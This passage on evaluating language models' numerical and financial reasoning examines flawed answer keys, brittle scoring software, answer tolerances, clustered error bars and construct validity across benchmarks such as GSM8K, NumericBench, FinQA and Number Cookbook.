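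Across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the questions flagged in this way had evident flaws. On GSM8K, Truong and colleagues compared the flags with the 88 invalid questions that Vendrow's group had found among 997. Their measures found these questions faster than simpler methods did, but each measure missed some that another caught. The calculation takes about a minute for a benchmark of 1,000 questions. It can flag sound questions if a benchmark mixes unrelated skills, because a question about an unusual skill also has a weak link to the total score. For NumericBench, it would make sense to run the calculation separately on each task.

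Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, extend the formula that Gwiazda and colleagues used to select questions. The probability that a model matches the key is

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e<sup>−a(θ − b)</sup>)

As before, θ is the model's ability, b the question's difficulty and a its discrimination. The new terms are c, the chance that a very weak model matches the key, and d, the chance that an arbitrarily strong one does. If the key is correct, d is close to 1 even for a difficult question, because a strong enough model will get it right, and if the key is wrong, d is close to 0. Land and Bikel fit each question twice, with d fixed at 1 and then at 0, and flag it if 0 fits better.

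Land and Bikel ran 114 models on about 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks, including a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, and flagged 874 questions on which strong models disagreed with the answer key. About 81% of the flagged questions had a wrong reference answer or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the others. Among the 200 most suspicious, 95% had wrong reference answers. To decide which answers were wrong, they had GPT-5.4 weigh the opinions of several strong models. Because the flags also depend on strong models' answers, the 95% is probably too high for questions on which those models make the same mistake.

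They also found that errors spread from one benchmark to another. Benchmark makers often build new sets from old ones, and faults in GSM8K reappear unchanged in benchmarks derived from it. A reference answer can also become wrong when someone edits a question without updating the answer. GSM-NoOp, a GSM8K variant from the paper that introduced GSM-Symbolic, adds a supposedly irrelevant sentence to each question and keeps the old answer. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* retested models on all of these questions and, separately, on only those where the added sentence really was irrelevant.

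### The ceiling on scores

If a share e of the reference answers is wrong, a model that always answers correctly scores about 1 − e. Suppose 9% are wrong and two models have true accuracies of 99% and 97%. They score roughly 90.1% and 88.3%, so the gap between them hardly shrinks. But the second model makes three times as many mistakes as the first, and this is much harder to see when their apparent error rates are 9.9% and 11.7%.

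Models can score higher than the fault rates suggest, because they often match the reference answer on a badly written question. In the audit by Vendrow and colleagues, the average model made 10.1 errors on the 300 GSM8K questions before the revision and 5.2 after it, so the 27 faulty questions accounted for about five errors. A model that made no other errors would have scored 98.4%. The same calculation for SVAMP, where errors fell from 18.8 to 4.3, gives 95.2%.

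About half of the average model's errors on GSM8K were real mistakes rather than the result of bad labels. Developers are therefore wrong to blame bad labels for the last few percent of errors, as they often do to justify retiring a benchmark.

Luck on the faulty questions can hide differences between strong models. If each model independently had a one-half chance of matching the answer key on each of the 88 invalid questions among 997, the gap between two equally good models would have a standard deviation of 6.6 questions, or about 0.7 percentage points. That is large compared with the differences between the top models. On the 274 cleaned GSM8K questions, DeepSeek-R1 made one error, OpenAI's o1 two, and DeepSeek-V3 three.

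Rankings can change a lot as a result. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-last to second on GSM8K after the revision. Their reasons for calling a question invalid include faulty marking, so R1 may have risen partly because the marking software had misread its answers.

In FinanceReasoning, DeepSeek-V3's score on CodeFinQA rose from 61.8% to 85.4% after the update, while R1's rose from 60.9% to 87.4%, putting R1 ahead. Only 14% of the questions changed, so new wording and answers can account for at most 14 points of each gain. The rest must come from the scoring instructions, which Tang and colleagues rewrote at the same time to specify units, signs and decimal places, while also narrowing the tolerance.

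### A score below chance in NumericBench

Some of NumericBench's published scores appear to result from a faulty answer key. Li and colleagues don't discuss this, and the calculation below is based on their results table.

| Model | Stock retrieval | Weather retrieval | Weather comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 37.5 | 15.4 | 64.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 47.5 | 10.9 | 35.8 |
| GLM-4-Long | 19.5 | 8.4 | 21.6 |
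| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.4 | 23.1 | 35.8 |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B | 19.3 | 24.9 | 33.6 |

A model that guesses among eight options on 1,000 questions gets 12.5% on average, with a standard deviation of √(0.125 × 0.875 / 1,000), or 1.05 percentage points. DeepSeek-V3's 10.9% on weather retrieval is 1.5 standard deviations below that average, which could easily happen by chance in a table of a hundred scores. GLM-4-Long's 8.4% is 3.9 standard deviations below. Fewer than one in 10,000 random guessers would score so low, so something steered the model away from the option marked correct. GPT-4o's 15.4% is a little above chance, but it got 64.2% on weather comparisons, which use the same kind of records at the same length and also have dates as options.

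There are four obvious explanations.

**Unanswered questions.** If GLM-4-Long gave no usable answer to a third of the questions and guessed on the rest, it would score 8.4%.

Suppose the question is when humidity first exceeded 80%, and the options include a later day with 97%. A model that looks for a striking value will choose the later day, which is wrong. If this happened on a third of the questions and the model guessed on the others, it would again score 8.4%.

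When a question's wording is ambiguous, the arithmetic is the same, but the model has a defensible reason for its choice. For example, "first reach" can be read in two ways.

**Wrong reference answers.** These don't affect a model that guesses, since a random choice matches a wrong key as often as a right one. They hurt only a model that finds the right answer. If a model solves a share s of the questions and guesses on the others, and a share e of the keys is wrong, its score is

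s(1 − e) + (1 − s)/8

This is below one eighth only if e is more than seven eighths. GPT-4o's result also requires a very high e. After allowing for lucky guesses, GPT-4o solved about 59% of the weather comparisons. If it could solve as many retrieval questions, 83% of the keys would have to be wrong to bring it down to 15.4%. Scattered mistakes don't produce an error rate that high, but a bug in a labelling script or a mismatch between the question and answer files could.

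Item-by-item results would separate these explanations:

| Cause | What the results would look like |
| --- | --- |
| Unanswered questions | Blank or malformed replies, probably more of them in the long half of the set |
| Attractive wrong options | Wrong choices that cluster on one kind of date, and better scores once random dates replace the options |
| Ambiguous wording | Wrong choices that match the date under another reading, and good scores where both readings give the same date |
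| Wrong reference answers | Several strong models that agree on another option, and a program that gives the same answer when run on the records |

Running a program on the records needs only the public data, so anyone can do it.

There is already a hint of this in the published table. In both stock retrieval and weather retrieval, the model must find the first date on which an attribute passes a threshold, so a model that is good at one should be good at the other. Across the ten models, however, the correlation between the two scores is −0.47, while between stock retrieval and weather comparison it is 0.57. Truong and colleagues look for the same pattern in single questions. With only ten models, it could be chance. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 also improved sharply when Li and colleagues later replaced these questions with ones about the last date, even though the records stayed about the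 same length. Unanswered questions are therefore an unlikely explanation for those two models' earlier scores, and the problem is more likely in the questions, the options or the key.

#### The human score of 100%

The main evidence that the reference answers are correct is that the three students scored 100% on all nine retrieval, comparison and summary tasks. Li and colleagues don't report the number of questions, the tools, the time allowed, or whether the students had also helped to label the answers.

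The students can't have read the whole test. Li and colleagues estimate that the retrieval, comparison, summary and sequence questions contain about 180 million tokens of input. Reading that at 250 words a minute would take about 9,000 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work for each student. So they must have answered a sample or used software, as their perfect scores on long counts also suggest.

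The score is also out of line with other human baselines. Experts scored 96% on DROP and 91% on FinQA, where crowd workers scored 51%. NumericBench's printed prompt for list questions doesn't specify whether positions start at 0 or 1, so a perfect score suggests that somebody had told the students the convention or that the answer options revealed it.

What we can conclude from the 100% depends on the missing details. If the students used the script that produced the key, their score shows only that the script gives the same answer twice. If they worked independently, a perfect score on even a small sample is evidence against a massive fault. With 83% of the key's answers wrong, the chance of matching five in a row would be about one in 7,000. But even thirty matches out of thirty would be compatible with a key that is wrong one time in ten.

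## Scoring the answers

Even with a correct key, a program still has to check whether the model's answer matches it. Suppose the reference answer is 1250 and a model ends its reply with "So the fund gained about $1,250.00 over the year." The program first extracts the answer by finding the words that state it. Then it normalises the answer by removing differences that shouldn't matter, here the dollar sign, the comma and the ".00". Finally, it compares the result with the key under the benchmark's rule. An error at any step can make the program mark a right answer wrong, and the published score doesn't show when this has happened.

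Scoring software can mark correct answers wrong, as happened on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models. For a set of 1,324 hard maths problems, the software required each reply to end with a fixed sentence beginning "Final answer is". *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that the software found no answer in replies that used other words or put the result in a box, as many models do. It also couldn't read "100%" and treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different numbers. When Hugging Face replaced the software and re-evaluated all 3,751 models, the average score rose by 4.66 points. The scores of DeepSeek models, which usually box their answers, almost tripled. A similar fault might explain part of the 64-point gap between two frontier models in Ni's 2026 re-test of NumericBench.

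A language model can also extract the answers. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4o mini pull the final number out of each worked solution. This works with any phrasing, but the extractor can pick the wrong number too, so somebody needs to check a sample by hand.

### How the leaderboard lost DROP

The same leaderboard had a worse problem in 2023, when Hugging Face added DROP. Most models scored below 10 out of 100, including models that did well on the other benchmarks. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard* post about the problem traces the low scores to two faults.

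The first was in normalisation. Suppose the key is 10, and the model writes 10, leaves a blank line and carries on with a new passage about a census, imitating the layout of its prompt. The software then did the following:

1. It split the text at spaces, hyphens and vertical bars. A line break is none of these, so "10", the blank line and "Passage:" stayed together as one piece.
2. It removed punctuation, in this case the colon.
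3. It rewrote every piece that was a number as a decimal. The key became 10.0, but the model's piece had a word attached, so the software left it alone.
4. It compared the words in the two texts. "10" doesn't match "10.0", so the model got nothing.

The second fault was the stop rule, which ended a model's output at the first full stop, so an answer of 12.25 became 12. None of the five models that Hugging Face and its partners examined closely got any decimal answers right. The rule also hurt good models on whole-number answers. They followed the prompt's layout, gave the answer, then began writing the next question and continued until its first full stop. DROP's main score gives partial credit for overlapping words, so the extra text lowered it.

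Hugging Face tested cutting the saved outputs at the first line break instead and recalculated the scores. DROP scores then correlated with the models' other results, as expected. But this couldn't recover digits missing because generation had stopped too early. In about 10% of cases, the correct answer was a decimal and the model's output began correctly but stopped at the decimal point. Many other outputs might also have ended too soon. Hugging Face estimated that it would have to rerun more than half the examples, and the full leaderboard update had already taken eight years of GPU time. Its software also followed DROP's official scoring code closely, so a proper repair meant writing a new evaluation. Hugging Face removed DROP from the leaderboard.

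The official code had been public for years and probably caused little trouble while reading systems returned only an answer. It began to fail when people applied it to models that keep writing after the answer. GSM8K had a similar problem on the same leaderboard, where output stopped at the first colon. A solution that read "we add the three speeds and divide by 3:" ended before the calculation. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* gives this as one reason for replacing the whole set of benchmarks.

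### How far apart the options are

Multiple choice avoids most of these problems, because the program only has to find a letter. It also has a known chance level. But the distance between the right and wrong options can greatly change a question's difficulty.

The published NumericBench item about the largest sum of three consecutive numbers is an extreme case. In order of size, and to four decimals, its options are:

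21501.7058, 21501.7527, 21501.9642, 21501.9737, 21502, 21502.0327, 21502.7354, 21502.8145

Li and colleagues don't say which option is correct. Suppose it is 21501.9737. The next lower option is 0.0095 away, so a model that calculates the sum and picks the closest option needs a total within about 0.005 of the true one, or about one part in four million. If it finds the right three numbers but rounds each to two decimals before adding, it will choose a wrong option about 18% of the time. If it rounds them to one decimal, it will be right about 13% of the time, no better than guessing.

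When the answer options are close together, a model can find the right three numbers among a hundred, which is the interesting part of the task, and still score at chance. If the options were a few thousand apart, a rough estimate would be enough. Both versions are reasonable, but they test different things, and a score on one is weak evidence of performance on the other.

Distractors are more useful when each one matches a likely mistake. InternLM2-Math, a model that Li and colleagues tried on this item, began by looking for the three largest numbers in the list, which the question did not ask for. If their sum had been an option, choosing it would have revealed the misunderstanding. Options within about one unit of each other don't show which mistake a model made.

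When the options are close together, a small slip can also hurt a model's score as much as a large one. Another published item asks for the sum of the positions of the 300 smallest numbers, with options between 146,721 and 146,738. In a list of 1,000, swapping one wrong number into the group changes the sum by 333 on average, far more than the range of the options. A model that makes this mistake can only pick the nearest option or guess.

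### Rounding, tolerance and units

When a model writes its own number, the benchmark needs a rule for how close it must be to the correct answer. NumericBench scores arithmetic to two decimal places, an absolute tolerance of about 0.005 whatever the size of the answer. The numbers in these questions have up to six digits before the decimal point and three after it. Dividing one by another of similar size gives a result like 3.27, which requires three correct digits, while multiplying two of the largest can require fourteen, twelve of them before the decimal point. Li and colleagues found that models did about equally well on addition, subtraction and division but extremely badly on multiplication. Long multiplication is hard for language models anyway, but the rounding rule must account for part of the gap.

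Rounding to two decimals also creates ties, because the sum of two three-decimal numbers ends in 5 about one time in ten. The rule taught in school rounds ties up, so 2.675 becomes 2.68. Python's rounding function returns 2.67 because Python stores 2.675 as a slightly smaller number. If the answer key came from a program that uses this function and the model followed the school rule, they would disagree on roughly one addition in twenty.

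Most financial benchmarks use a relative tolerance instead. An answer ŷ counts as correct if

|ŷ − y| / |y| ≤ ε

where y is the reference answer and ε is the tolerance. The choice of ε varies a lot. BizBench, the collection that includes CodeFinQA, allows 1%, and Tang and colleagues allow 0.2%. Xie, Orel and colleagues (2025), in *FINCHAIN*, a set of financial problems generated from templates, allow 5%, on the grounds that auditors generally regard deviations below 5% of a base figure such as earnings as immaterial. That is a poor reason. The auditors' threshold is about whether an error in a company's accounts would mislead its readers, and it has no bearing on whether somebody did a calculation correctly. For a bond worth 854 euros, 5% would allow an error of 43 euros in either direction. The formula also fails when the reference answer is 0, as it would be for the price change of a share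 that didn't move.

#### One answer under three rules

One FinanceMath question gives a fund's returns in three years as 14%, −10% and −2% and asks for the return over the whole period. The calculation is 1.14 × 0.90 × 0.98 − 1, or 0.548%. If a model answers 0.55%, a scoring program that rounds both numbers to two decimals marks it correct. A tolerance of 1% also accepts the answer, which is 0.36% too high, but a tolerance of 0.2% rejects it. The original question didn't specify the number of decimals, so the strictest rule would penalize the model for ordinary rounding.

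The table adds three real answers from DeepSeek-R1, with the same rules applied.

| Question | Reference | Answer | Off by | Equal to two decimals | Within 0.2% | Within 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Return over three years (%) | 0.548 | 0.55 | 0.36% | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Price of a put option ($) | 5.46 | 5.44 | 0.37% | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Price of a two-year bond (€) | 854.466 | 851.299 | 0.37% | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
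| Mortgage principal repaid in a year ($) | 4,597 | 4,634 | 0.80% | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

On the option question, R1 used the right formula but rounded too much along the way. On the bond question, it wrongly added a risk premium to the first year's interest rate. Both answers are off by 0.37%, so a scorer using any sensible tolerance would accept both or reject both, even though only the bond answer comes from a wrong method.

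Calculation errors are common. Tang and colleagues sorted 80 of R1's failures and attributed 32 to calculation. They also found a way to separate these errors from others without loosening the scoring tolerance. They gave R1's reasoning to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which turned it into a program that computed the answer. This corrected 91.7% of the calculation errors on their hardest questions and raised accuracy from 83.2% to 87.8%.

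#### Percentages, signs and the remedy

Units cause larger disagreements than rounding. A return of 1% equals a return of 0.01, but a program that compares the bare numbers would treat them as differing by a factor of 100. FinanceMath's scoring avoided this by disregarding units and signs, but that was too lenient. Tang and colleagues report that it counted answers such as 0.01, 10 and 1% as equivalent. Ignoring signs is worse, because it accepts changes in the wrong direction. In one question from another set, a company's costs fell by 5.81%, and a rule that ignores signs would also accept a rise of 5.81%.

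Tang and colleagues concluded that evaluation had been too lax. They revised the questions to state the unit, percentage format, sign and number of decimals, then enforced the 0.2% margin. A strict margin is fair only if the question specifies the form of the answer. The fund question, for example, now asks for three decimals.

Despite the narrower margin, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 both scored higher on all four revised sets, including CodeFinQA. On FinanceMath, V3 rose from 58.5% to 59.5% and R1 from 71.0% to 83.5%. Clearer instructions and corrected answer keys evidently helped the models more than the narrower margin hurt them. Tang and colleagues could have isolated the margin's effect by scoring the same replies under both margins.

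### FinQA's two scores

In FinQA, Chen and colleagues respond to these problems differently, by scoring the method as well as the result. The model answers each question by writing a short program, as the experts who wrote the questions did. Execution accuracy is the share of programs that produce the reference answer. Program accuracy is the share that are mathematically equivalent to the expert's program once symbols have replaced the numbers, so the order in which a program adds two figures doesn't matter.

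Execution accuracy can be too high, because a faulty program sometimes gives the right number. One question asks for the percentage change in the total fair value of a company's unvested shares. There were 762 shares in 2009 and 713 in 2010, with an average value of $42 in both years. The expert multiplied shares by value for each year and then calculated the change, −6.4%. The model ignored the values and calculated the change in the number of shares, which is also −6.4%, because the $42 cancels out. If the average value had risen to $45 in 2010, the right answer would have been +0.3%, but the model would still have given −6.4%. Yes-or-no questions are even easier to get right by luck.

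Program accuracy can be too harsh, since many questions have more than one correct program. Chen and colleagues list the model's program for the unvested shares as an error, yet an analyst who noticed that both values were 42 might take the same shortcut on purpose. The two programs are algebraically identical if both 42s are replaced by the same symbol, but not if each table cell gets its own.

The two experts who answered FinQA questions averaged 91.2% on execution accuracy and 87.5% on program accuracy. The best system scored 61.2% and 58.9%. (The paper's introduction still gives the system's execution accuracy as 65%, a figure that a software bug had inflated.) Experts seldom reach the right number by accident, so the 3.7-point gap between their scores is probably mostly due to valid programs that differ from the reference. Execution accuracy is therefore likely to be the more accurate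 measure for people, but program accuracy could be more accurate for a weak model, which may reach more right numbers by accident.

### Answers that never arrive

Some replies contain no answer to compare. Suppose a model gets 60 questions out of 100 right and 20 wrong, and on the other 20 its output breaks off before it reaches an answer. Its score is 60% if missing answers count as wrong and 75% if they are excluded. The first figure is how often a user would get a right answer, and the second is how often the model is right when it answers.

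NumericBench's published results mix the two approaches. Li and colleagues excluded four models specialised in mathematics after getting replies such as one that repeated −8509 until the output ended. But they kept scores for Qwen2.5-72B and the smallest Llama model that were based on only some of the items, and listed them in the same table as scores for models that attempted every question.

Answers in the wrong format also need careful scoring. MetaMath-Llemma, one of the excluded models, answered an item with the number 1566 when the prompt asked for a letter. The correct value was 1572, so the answer was wrong anyway, but a program looking for a letter would have rejected 1572 too. MAmmoTH ended its reply with "Option: D", which Li and colleagues also describe as the wrong format, although a program with slightly looser matching rules would have extracted the D.

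Models can refuse questions for reasons unrelated to numerical reasoning. Spörer (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, put 2,967 questions about 495 annual reports to twenty models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 refused 20 of them through the company's own interface but answered all 20 through another provider. Eight of the refused questions concerned the distiller Kweichow Moutai, whose report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping, and six concerned Nintendo, for no apparent reason. Refusals made up only 0.08% of the Chinese models' attempts, so they hardly affected the averages, but a benchmark built mainly on Chinese companies' reports could produce many more. Researchers who publish refusal rates should therefore name the interface as well as the model.

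Spörer also separates errors, where a model takes a real figure from the wrong row or year, from hallucinations, where the figure has no support in the report. Mistral 3 was more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro (81.3% against 76.6%) but hallucinated in 13.0% of cases against 0.08%. Many users would prefer Gemini, but would have chosen Mistral on accuracy alone. Claude Opus 4.6 marked the answers, with instructions to allow for rounding and differences in units. It also came first in accuracy, so a second judge from another company would have been a worthwhile check.

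### Sampling error and shared series

Even perfect marking leaves some uncertainty, because a benchmark asks only some of the questions it could have asked. The calculation used earlier for a random guesser works for any model. If it gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 50% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so its 95% confidence interval extends about 3 points either way. On retrieval from number lists, DeepSeek-V3 scored 47.2% and Llama 3.1 405B scored 44.6%. If the two scores are treated as separate samples, the 2.6-point difference has a standard error of 2.2 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

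Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing two models question by question. If the same questions are hard for both, this shared difficulty cancels out of the difference in scores, which reduces the standard error. Miller calculates that about 1,000 questions are enough to detect a three-point difference 80% of the time, but only if the scores contain no randomness from the models' sampling. If each model answers each question once, with some randomness, 1,000 questions would reliably detect only a difference of about six points under Miller's assumptions.

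All of this assumes that each question adds independent information. Ten questions about one stock series don't. If a model loses track of the rows in that series, several of its answers suffer, and the same goes for an unusual gap in the dates or a context that is too long for it. The standard error has to treat the questions about one series as a cluster. In a slightly simplified form of Miller's formula, it is

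SE<sub>clustered</sub> = (1/n) × √( Σ<sub>c</sub> ( Σ<sub>i</sub> (s<sub>i,c</sub> − s̄) )² )

Here s<sub>i,c</sub> is the score on question i in cluster c (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and s̄ is the average score. The inner sum adds the deviations from this average within one cluster. If the questions in a cluster are unrelated, the deviations mostly cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. If the model tends to get them right or wrong together, the deviations add up before they are squared, which makes the standard error larger.

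If a model answers ten questions on each of ten stock series and gets 9, 9, 9, 8, 8, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 0 right, its total is 50 out of 100, with an ordinary standard error of 5 points. The clustered standard error uses each series' deviation from the average of 5 correct answers. These deviations are 4, 4, 4, 3, 3, −2, −3, −4, −4 and −5, and their squares add up to 136, so the clustered standard error is √136 / 100, or 11.7 points. The 95% interval widens from 40–60% to 27–73%, and the hundred questions carry about as much information as eighteen independent ones.

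DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, or about sixteen per passage. For one Anthropic model, Miller found a standard error of 0.44 points with the ordinary formula and 1.34 with one that accounts for clustering by passage, so the score was about as precise as one from roughly 1,000 independent questions. *GYROval* (2026) applies a rule of thumb from survey research to language models, in which clustering multiplies the variance by 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the average number of questions per cluster and ρ measures how strongly their results agree. DROP's figures imply a ρ of about 0.5.

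Clustered errors tend to be too small when there are fewer than about 50 clusters, as *GYROval* points out, so even the 11.7 points in the example is probably an underestimate. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, estimates the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole clusters at random, but this doesn't solve the problem of having only a few clusters. For small tests, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends a Bayesian model in which every cluster has its own success rate.

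NumericBench's questions may be clustered by stock series and by template. Li and colleagues don't say whether the 1,000 items in each stock set come from 1,000 different series or whether some cover the same share over overlapping dates, but anyone could check this in the public files. All the stock retrieval questions come from only six templates. This doesn't matter for a claim about those six questions, but for a claim about how well a model retrieves numbers from stock records in general, the templates are a sample of six, which is too small for any formula to give a reliable margin of error.

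## What a score measures

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability that its makers claim it measures. If a model gets 17% of a benchmark's questions about share prices right, it may be misreading numbers, reading them correctly but losing count, or doing both well but replying in a form that the scoring software rejects. Construct validity is low if we can't tell from the score which of such explanations is right, even if the benchmark has a clean answer key, careful scoring and a small margin of error.

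The idea comes from psychology, where researchers can't observe a trait such as personality directly. Bean, Kearns and colleagues applied it to language model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* (2025). They narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to 2,189 with a keyword search, then to 522 with GPT-4o mini. From these, 29 expert reviewers kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The reviewers answered 21 questions about each paper, such as how it defines the ability being tested and how it scores the answers. Two reviewers independently read each of 46 papers and agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), so the percentages from this review are approximate.

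About 78% of the papers define what they measure, 53% give some evidence that the benchmark measures it, and only 16% use margins of error or statistical tests to compare models. NumericBench partly follows the eight recommendations Bean and colleagues make.

| Recommendation | NumericBench |
| --- | --- |
| Define the ability and measure its parts separately | Six abilities with their own questions |
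| Measure that ability and nothing else | List questions also depend on whether a model counts positions from 0 or 1 |
| Choose representative questions | Real stock and weather data, but only six templates for stock retrieval |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Hardly applies, because the data were newly collected or generated |
| Prepare for contamination (test questions in a model's training data) | One fixed, public set of questions |
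| Use statistics to compare models | Scores without margins of error |
| Analyse the errors | Five suggested causes, but no count of error types |
| Justify the benchmark's validity | A general argument that finance and weather forecasting need these skills |

For numerical reasoning, the advice to measure only the intended ability is the hardest to follow. Bean and colleagues point out that 21% of the benchmarks demand a particular output format, which can itself be difficult for a model. They suggest testing the format separately and allowing retries. For GSM8K, they would let models answer with an expression that the scoring program evaluates, so a model that wrote "48 + 48/2" would get credit for its reasoning even if it couldn't add. A benchmark for numeracy has to remove the need for reasoning instead.

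### Why a count comes out wrong

One NumericBench question asks for the number of days between 31 July and 13 December on which a share closed above its opening price. Suppose the right answer is 49 and a model replies 47. At least five things could have gone wrong, and we can't tell which from the reply alone.

| Cause | What the model did | Control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misread a number | Took an opening price of 9.4 for 9.9 | Replace the two prices with "up" or "down" and keep every row |
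| Lost its place | Skipped a week | Number the relevant days from 1 to 90 |
| Miscalculated | Marked each day correctly but added up the marks wrongly | Have the model write only the marks and let a program add them up |
| Misunderstood the question | Counted days on which the close was higher than the day before | Ask the same question about five days |
| Ran out of reasoning budget | Got as far as 2 December and guessed the rest | Raise the token limit and count the replies that reach it |

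If replacing the prices with "up" and "down" raises accuracy from 17% to 90%, the model was misreading or miscomparing prices. If accuracy hardly moves, the model probably loses its place or can't count that far. The control removes both the reading and the comparison of prices, so telling misreading from miscomparing would take another version, for example one with prices rounded to easily compared whole numbers.

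Comparing short and long series, as Li and colleagues do, doesn't separate the causes, because a shorter series has fewer numbers to misread, fewer rows to skip and fewer marks to add up, and it uses less of the reasoning budget.

Another approach is to group questions by the operation they need. *STQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about stock tables, does this for questions about forecast prices. Four models got between 66% and 87% right when they only had to compare a value with a threshold, but between 52.8% and 55.6% when they had to compare trends over several periods. *STQA* attributes the drop to the harder reasoning. Trend questions also need more values, so misreading could explain some of the drop. The trend scores match 19 and 20 right answers out of 36, so the set may be too small to rank the models.

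### Number Cookbook's approach

Yang and colleagues avoid most of these problems in Number Cookbook by removing the context. Each item has one or two numbers and a short instruction, so the model has no passage to search and little to misunderstand.

| Group | The 17 tasks |
| --- | --- |
| Arithmetic | Add, subtract, multiply, divide, divide and drop the remainder, find the remainder |
| Comparison | Find the larger or the smaller number |
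| Digits | Take the larger or the smaller digit at each position, add without carrying, find a given digit, count all digits, count one particular digit |
| Conversion | Convert to a decimal or to scientific notation, round to a number of significant digits |

Most of these tasks apply to several of the four number formats, from whole numbers to scientific notation. The benchmark uses 41 of the 68 possible combinations of task and format, leaving out those that make no sense, are too complicated or duplicate another task. A program generated 1,000 questions for every combination and length, with numbers of up to 20 digits for hard tasks and up to 100 for easy ones. Because each task is tested at different lengths, the results show the length at which a model begins to fail.

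Besides exact match, Yang and colleagues measure the share of correct digits and the error in the number's length. In their example, the right answer is 31415.92653582 and a model writes 425.925535321. Exact match gives 0. The digit score is 62%, because 8 of the 13 digits in the right answer match when the numbers are aligned at the decimal point. The length error is 3, because the model's whole part is two digits too short and its decimal part is one digit too long.

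These extra measures distinguish failures that get the same score under exact match. GPT-4o's accuracy on adding whole numbers fell from nearly 100% for the shortest numbers to 15% for the longest. Its answers had about the right length, but more of the digits were wrong as the numbers got longer. When models had to pick the larger of two long decimals, their answers were 30 to 60 digits off in length, although about 60% of the digits matched. A model must copy out the number it chooses, so a low score on this task may reflect poor copying more than poor comparison.

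### Ni's re-test

In August 2026, Ni published results for three model families on Number Cookbook, parts of NumericBench, and GSM-Symbolic, a version of GSM8K that changes the numbers in the problems. Gemini 3 ran at its lowest and highest reasoning settings. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3, minimal | Gemini 3, high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
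| Number Cookbook, ordinary lengths | 76.6 | 82.2 | 92.5 | 86.4 |
| Number Cookbook, out-of-range lengths | 40.2 | 50.0 | 63.4 | 85.0 |
| NumericBench, arithmetic | 84.2 | 71.0 | 77.0 | 77.2 |
| NumericBench, arithmetic in context | 84.8 | 73.2 | 77.2 | 77.0 |
| NumericBench, arithmetic with different digit lengths | 78.8 | 68.5 | 71.2 | 70.6 |
| NumericBench, lists of 100 numbers | 98.3 | 33.9 | 66.3 | 69.2 |
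| GSM-Symbolic, main set | 96.8 | 75.7 | 26.4 | 78.2 |
| GSM-Symbolic, one clause added | 94.3 | 85.5 | 10.5 | 56.3 |

GPT-5.4 comes last on Number Cookbook and first on everything else. Gemini 3 at its minimal setting leads Number Cookbook on numbers of ordinary length but comes last by a wide margin on the word problems. Ni concludes that skill with isolated numbers carries over only partly to numbers in context, and proposes that finding and using the relevant quantities in ordinary language is an additional ability.

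That is plausible, but a fault in how the replies were collected or marked would also reorder the models, and some of the scores look more like the result of such a fault. Frontier models score above 95% on GSM8K, so Gemini's 26.4% on the same kind of school problem is hard to explain by a lack of ability. Claude Opus 4.6 scored almost ten points higher on the word problems with an extra clause than on the main set, even though the clause adds a step to the solution.

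If Claude read the number lists as well as GPT-5.4 did, the scoring software must have rejected or misread about 66% of Claude's correct replies. That share is high, but repairing Hugging Face's leaderboard raised DeepSeek's scores by a similar factor. Claude may also have counted list positions from the wrong starting number, which would be a difference in convention, not in reading.

Ni does little to rule out such explanations. All the models ran through the same interface at temperature 0, which reduces randomness by making a model choose its most likely next token. Ni also reports digit scores, but only for GPT-5.4 and Claude on Number Cookbook. On ordinary lengths, GPT-5.4 got 89.5% of digits right but only 76.6% of whole answers, so many of its failures there were near misses. But a digit score doesn't help if the software has extracted the wrong number. Ni doesn't describe how the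 software found the answer in a reply, count the replies it couldn't read, or give the number of NumericBench questions. The paper also shows signs of haste. It gives 44 combinations in Number Cookbook instead of 41, and its reference list still contains a note to verify NumericBench's author list.

Reading fifty of Claude's failed replies to the list questions would probably show what the 33.9% measures. If most contain the right answer in an unexpected form, the score measures formatting. If most name other options, Claude either misread the lists or counted positions differently, and adding the counting convention to the prompt would show which.

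### The reasoning budget as a confounder

Ni's two Gemini columns are easier to interpret because they come from the same model. On out-of-range lengths, the high setting used about 21 times as many tokens per request and raised accuracy from 63.4% to 85.0%. On ordinary lengths, it lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 86.4%. Ni calls this drop overthinking, but some long replies may also have reached a limit before giving an answer.

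Even this comparison doesn't cleanly separate reasoning from answering directly. At the minimal setting, Gemini produced no hidden reasoning but wrote 169 tokens per reply, against 38 at the high setting. The questions were the same, so most of the extra tokens were probably working or explanation. A longer reply also contains more numbers that the scoring software could extract instead of the answer.

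Ni also divides the Number Cookbook tasks into those that test whether a model reads a number correctly, such as comparing two numbers or converting a fraction, and those that test whether it carries out a procedure, such as multiplication. On out-of-range lengths, the high setting raised accuracy by 28.7 points on procedures and 9.3 on reading. Ni infers that reasoning gives a model working memory for carrying digits but can't repair a number it misread at the start. This is plausible, but reading tasks had higher scores to begin with, so they had less room to improve. The division is also somewhat arbitrary, since it classes counting a number's digits as reading but finding its third digit as a procedure.

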